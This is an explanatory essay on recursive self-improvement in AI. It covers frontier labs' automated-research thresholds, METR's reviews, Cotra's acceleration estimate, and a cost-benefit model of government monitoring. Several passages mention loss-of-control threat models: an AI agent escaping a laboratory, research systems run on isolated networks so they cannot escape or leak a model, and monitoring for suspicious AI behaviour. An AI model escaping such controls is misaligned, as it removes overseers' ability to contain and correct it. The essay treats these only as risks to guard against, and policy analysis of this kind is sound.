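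Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is probably not the only possible cause of a sudden jump in capability, since a single discovery by human researchers could also produce one. But that jump would happen once, whereas RSI could keep progress fast for as long as the loop sustained itself. RSI is therefore important to any assessment of the most extreme scenarios. This doesn't make slower dangers less serious, because five years of warning helps only if governments act on it.

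Sceptics reply that even very fast improvement in AI would change the world slowly. Chan and colleagues take this possibility seriously. AI might become superhuman in areas such as mathematics and hacking long before it became superhuman in general. Even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because scientists would still have to run experiments, manufacturers to set up supply chains for specialised materials, and everyone to comply with regulations. The slow adoption of AI so far supports the sceptics.

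Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that factories, armies or hospitals would change overnight. It is less reassuring about harms that don't depend on adoption, such as those caused by an agent that escapes from a laboratory without ever having customers, or by criminals who use AI without a licence. Slow adoption could even make some attacks worse, if hospitals and water companies took years to install AI defences while attackers used each new model right away.

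### What counts as a threshold

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report focused too heavily on full automation. The company argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR reviewed this argument in May and objected that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it, which could add to the same danger. For example, a laboratory working five times as fast with people still in charge would look safe in an assessment that considered only full automation.

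METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. With only the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in its staff survey as a "no". METR then revised its review to account for changes that Anthropic planned to make, but kept its criticism about acceleration before full automation.

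Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, now covers both cases. Zinner describes two ways the company can reach the policy's threshold for automated research. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is close to the second degree of RSI, in which AI could do all the research. Anthropic says Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to meeting this condition.

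The other way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that its models are improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The new pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the increase, and even greater acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. A company could meet all these conditions while people still run every project and AI only assists them.

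Reaching the threshold leads mainly to more monitoring and research, not to a pause. Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and will report on its progress with outside review. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following them on its own. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called an earlier version from February "a plan of action, not a set of commitments."

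Anthropic finished one part of this plan before it announced that it had met the threshold. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it completed an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, for which it had set a deadline of January 2027. The system should make misuse harder, but it does little about the dangers of an AI that does research inside the company.

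OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own thresholds in 2025, and either company may have changed them since. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it gives every OpenAI researcher as much help as a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI must then tighten its security. The "Critical" level is full automation of AI research. One sign of this is that, for several months, OpenAI makes each generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that level, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

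The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has one capability level for AI that has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. Both levels call for stronger protection against model theft. Google DeepMind also said it would review the safety of such models before using them internally on a large scale, so the review doesn't depend on public release.

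If AI doubled a laboratory's rate of progress, the laboratory could be past Anthropic's threshold but still well short of the fivefold speed-up at which OpenAI's framework would stop development.

### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold

On 2 November, Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration part of its threshold. METR published its assessment three days later. The next day, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She was giving her own opinion, and had neither contributed to her METR colleagues' assessment nor seen the unredacted version.

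She argues that METR's findings match the two main conditions in Anthropic's policy: Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably responsible for most of the increase.

Cotra's reading is plausible, but the public evidence doesn't establish it. The policy requires a doubling of the *fastest* pace that Anthropic sustained without much help from AI, whereas METR's baseline may have been an unusually slow period. METR's estimate is also uncertain enough that the true figure could be well below the threshold.

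People with better access were divided about an earlier date. In its November review of the August risk report, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. But Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. The threshold is an early warning, so crossing it doesn't mean a catastrophe is likely.

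Sam McCandlish, who oversees the policy at Anthropic, wrote on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. ETV Bharat quotes him saying that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Five days after the report, the company announced that it had met the threshold. It relied partly on the models it expected to build, whereas Cotra relies on acceleration that METR had already measured.

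A company has good reason to consider forecasts in its risk assessments, because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when developers built the models, and a company that waits for a clear trend will act late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and its redactions kept METR from describing the forecasts METR had seen. Zinner also found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, although the decision concerned one of the company's most important safety thresholds.

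Cotra thinks the question is urgent because the acceleration could compound. She reasons that if AI has doubled the pace at which models improve, it must have sped up algorithmic progress by more than that, perhaps two- to threefold, because training compute also contributes and hasn't sped up. She assumes that researchers' labour and experimental compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows only with the square root of labour, and AI must have made researchers about four to nine times as fast. Because ideas also get harder to find, she settles on roughly tenfold. If better models make researchers faster still, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

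That extrapolation depends on several rough assumptions, and Cotra acknowledges this about the tenfold figure. It also requires each new model to contribute enough to research to sustain the acceleration, and the rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggested that models weren't yet contributing that much. But if Cotra is right, a company that reached its threshold in November 2026 would have only months to put new safeguards in place.

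### Three priorities for governments

Chan and colleagues recommend that governments urgently get a clearer view of how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They argue that governments must act in advance because AI could improve faster than normal policymaking can respond.

To see more of what happens inside AI companies, governments could require them to report to officials and independent auditors. The reports could cover how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms improve, and how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending breakdown would help determine whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself. Companies could also report incidents with internal systems and explain how they decide to use those systems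 more widely. Governments could go further and have independent evaluators test models before internal use, or place inspectors inside the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants.

A government could let a company continue development only if it monitors its automated research well, or could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period. It could work with data centres on ways to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. Some AI systems that do research might have to run on isolated networks so that they couldn't escape or leak a model. Governments could also support safety research with prizes or grants of compute, share information about incidents with one another, and develop ways to verify an international agreement.

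These powers also carry risks. Chan and colleagues note that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. Delay would also postpone benefits such as new medical treatments.

Preparing society includes writing emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control over AI, and finding safe ways for officials to use AI to act faster. Chan and colleagues also want better medical defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, and safeguards that keep governments' use of AI within the law. Many of these measures take years to put in place, so a government that waited for proof of an intelligence explosion would start too late.

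Information from inside AI companies is most valuable if recursive self-improvement (RSI) comes before transformative AI, because there would be few other signs of it. Medical defences, emergency plans and limits on government power would be useful in either order, so a government that doesn't know which order to expect has good reason to start with them. It can also justify paying for information from inside the companies even if it thinks RSI is fairly unlikely to come first.

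### When early monitoring pays

Early monitoring of AI companies can be worthwhile even if RSI is unlikely to come first. Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring costs 5 units and reduces the expected loss from a catastrophe by 40 units if RSI comes first, and by nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that RSI comes first, monitoring is worthwhile when 40p is greater than 5, or p is above 12.5%. A government that thought TAI was six times as likely to come first would still have good reason to fund it.

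Monitoring might also help if TAI comes first, for example by revealing a dangerous model before its release. If it reduces the expected loss by b units in that case, it is worthwhile when

40p + b(1 − p) > 5

| Benefit if TAI comes first (b) | Monitoring pays if the probability of RSI first is above |
|---|---|
| −3 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 2.8% |
| More than 5 | Always pays |

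A negative benefit means monitoring does harm in that order, perhaps by needlessly delaying useful products. If the benefit exceeds 5 units, monitoring is worth doing in both orders, so the government doesn't need to estimate p.

The government could also wait until it knows whether RSI is coming first, and pay for monitoring only if it is. Suppose monitoring helps only if RSI comes first, and waiting leaves a 50% chance of starting in time. Waiting is then worth 15p, because with probability p the government would pay 5 units for an average benefit of 20. Starting now is worth 40p − 5, which is more only if p is above 20%.

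So the option to wait can make it reasonable to delay monitoring at probabilities that would otherwise justify starting now. The size of this effect depends on warning time. If waiting left a 90% chance of starting in time, the government should start now only if p were above about 56%. If that chance were 12.5% or less, waiting would have no value and the threshold would return to 12.5%.
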